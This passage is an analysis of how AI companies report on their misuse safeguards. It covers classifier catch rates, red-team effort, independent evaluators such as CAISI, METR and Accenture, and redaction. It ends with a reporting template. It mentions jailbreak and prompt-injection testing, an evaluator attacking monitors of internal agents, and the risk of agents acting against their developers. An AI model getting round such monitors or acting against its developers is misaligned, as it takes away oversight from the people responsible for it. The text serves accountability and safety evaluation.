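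| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate in ordinary use | Under 5% of sessions (Fable 5 at launch) | Not checked | Not checked |
| Firing rate on FrontierBench | 5%, down from 42% | 0% (Sol) | Not checked |
| Detection rate | 407 of 410 undisguised exploit runs (Fable 5) | Not checked | Not checked |
| Red-team effort | About 1,000 hours on similar safeguards; 74 hours by one firm on Fable 5.1 | Not checked | Not checked |
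| Form of the safety argument | System cards and Risk Reports | Safety cases, since November 2026 | Inability and control cases, described in 2025 |

The FrontierBench figures, which Mowshowitz reported, are the only ones here from a shared test. They suggest that Sol's users are interrupted less often on such tasks, but they don't show which company stops more misuse. Sol's classifiers might be more accurate, or OpenAI might permit work that Anthropic blocks.

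Even if every provider published a catch rate, the rates would be hard to compare, because each is a share of the requests that the provider has decided to block. A company with a narrow policy can score 99% while answering questions that another company would count as misses. For a fair comparison, an independent tester would have to send the same harmful and harmless requests to every provider's released product and spend the same number of hours attacking each.

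### Who can check

The US government's CAISI tested both the original and repaired versions of Fable 5's safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the launch version of the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to releases that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It has also promised to assign technical staff to help the testers, provide computing for their work, and share new safeguards so that they can test repairs. None of these commitments includes publishing the results.

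Since October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have also had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

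METR could use this access to examine misuse safeguards, but its published work at the company has concerned other risks. Its first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but assessed the risk that agents used inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. A METR review of a company therefore doesn't necessarily include a test of whether the public can get help with a weapon from the company's models.

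The consulting firm Accenture has the clearest remit to show outsiders that the released model is dependable. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards among the firm's tasks. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

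Accenture is also the evaluator with the most obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer by deployment. Anthropic's own post, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but says neither exists yet. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to please its client. The same post names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as another evaluator. Its specialists would be well suited to testing the biology classifiers, which have the thinnest published record.

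OpenAI took a similar step in mid-November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | How results reach the public | Misuse safeguards included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Anthropic's models and safeguards before release | Anthropic has reported CAISI's overall judgement | Yes |
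| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards for cybersecurity | Anthropic printed interim findings in the system card | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, information and staff | Its own reports, with limited redactions | Not in its first report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | No reporting standard yet | Yes |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | Their own reports, with possible redactions and delays | Depends on the agreed scope |

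Access alone doesn't guarantee a useful check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests are especially important for safeguards that change every few weeks. An evaluator who keeps a private set of harmful requests can rerun it after each revision to see whether fewer interruptions came with more missed harmful requests.

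### How much to keep secret

Providers have good reason to withhold some details, because an attacker who knows exactly where a classifier's boundary lies can write requests that fall just outside it, and one who sees a successful jailbreak can copy it. Anthropic says it redacted text from the public version of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 because some of it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and some was commercially sensitive and would not benefit the public enough to justify disclosure.

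The first reason applies much more strongly to some facts than to others. The wording of a jailbreak, the classifier's weights and its private test questions would help an attacker far more than a catch rate, a sample size or a number of red-teaming hours. A catch rate could still help a little, because an attacker who saw 99.9% for one subject and 90% for another would know where to start. A provider could reduce this risk by publishing a lower limit ("at least 95%") or by waiting until it has fixed the weakness. Anthropic evidently accepts some of this risk, since it published its automated attacker's 5% success rate against Fable 5.

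Hiding a safeguard's existence is harder to justify. After Anthropic reversed its hidden restriction on AI development, its developers told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The usual way to handle details that are too dangerous to publish is to show them to independent testers under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic did this with the Opus 4.6 risk report. METR (2026) read the full text and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable in scope and whether it agreed with the reasons for them. The public never saw the redacted passages but got an outside opinion about them.

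METR's November report shows the limits of this approach. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know the gaps exist. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says could often plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a different concern from keeping jailbreaks away from criminals. A provider that redacts a report on misuse safeguards should say which reason applies to each gap, since a catch rate for biology is unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

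### A reporting template

A provider could publish a one-page summary with every release and update it whenever a classifier, a threshold or the fallback model changes. The version below uses Fable's published figures, which come from Fable 5 at launch unless otherwise noted in the table. If publishing a figure would be dangerous, an outside tester could confirm that it exists and meets a stated standard.

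| Item | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Under 5% of sessions | The exact rate, sample size, dates and products |
| Rate for the most affected users | Nothing | **Missing:** rates by subject or profession |
| Wrong blocks | 0.49% of harmless test requests refused on claude.ai | A false positive rate in ordinary use; how the test counted fallbacks |
| Dangerous abilities | Detailed tests of Mythos 5 in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Laboratory tests of its biological designs |
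| Catch rate, cybersecurity | 407 of 410 undisguised exploit runs | The rate for disguised requests in real traffic |
| Catch rate, biology | "Generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research (August) | **Missing:** any number, before or after the August change |
| Red-team effort, cybersecurity | About 1,000 hours on similar safeguards; 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 | Hours spent on Fable 5 in the private bounty |
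| Red-team effort, biology | Nothing for the new classifiers | **Missing:** hours, testers' skill and results |
| Time to repair | New classifier 19 days after the June suspension | **Missing:** a deadline for completing repairs |
| Fallback model | Attacker completed 57% of tasks on Opus 4.8; prompt-injection tests with fallback on (Fable 5.1) | The same prompt-injection tests at Fable 5's launch |
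| Remaining risk | Low for chemical and biological weapons (August) | **Missing:** a rating for cyber misuse |
| Outside checks | CAISI's overall judgement; interim results from the UK AI Security Institute | CAISI's test results; the Institute's final results |
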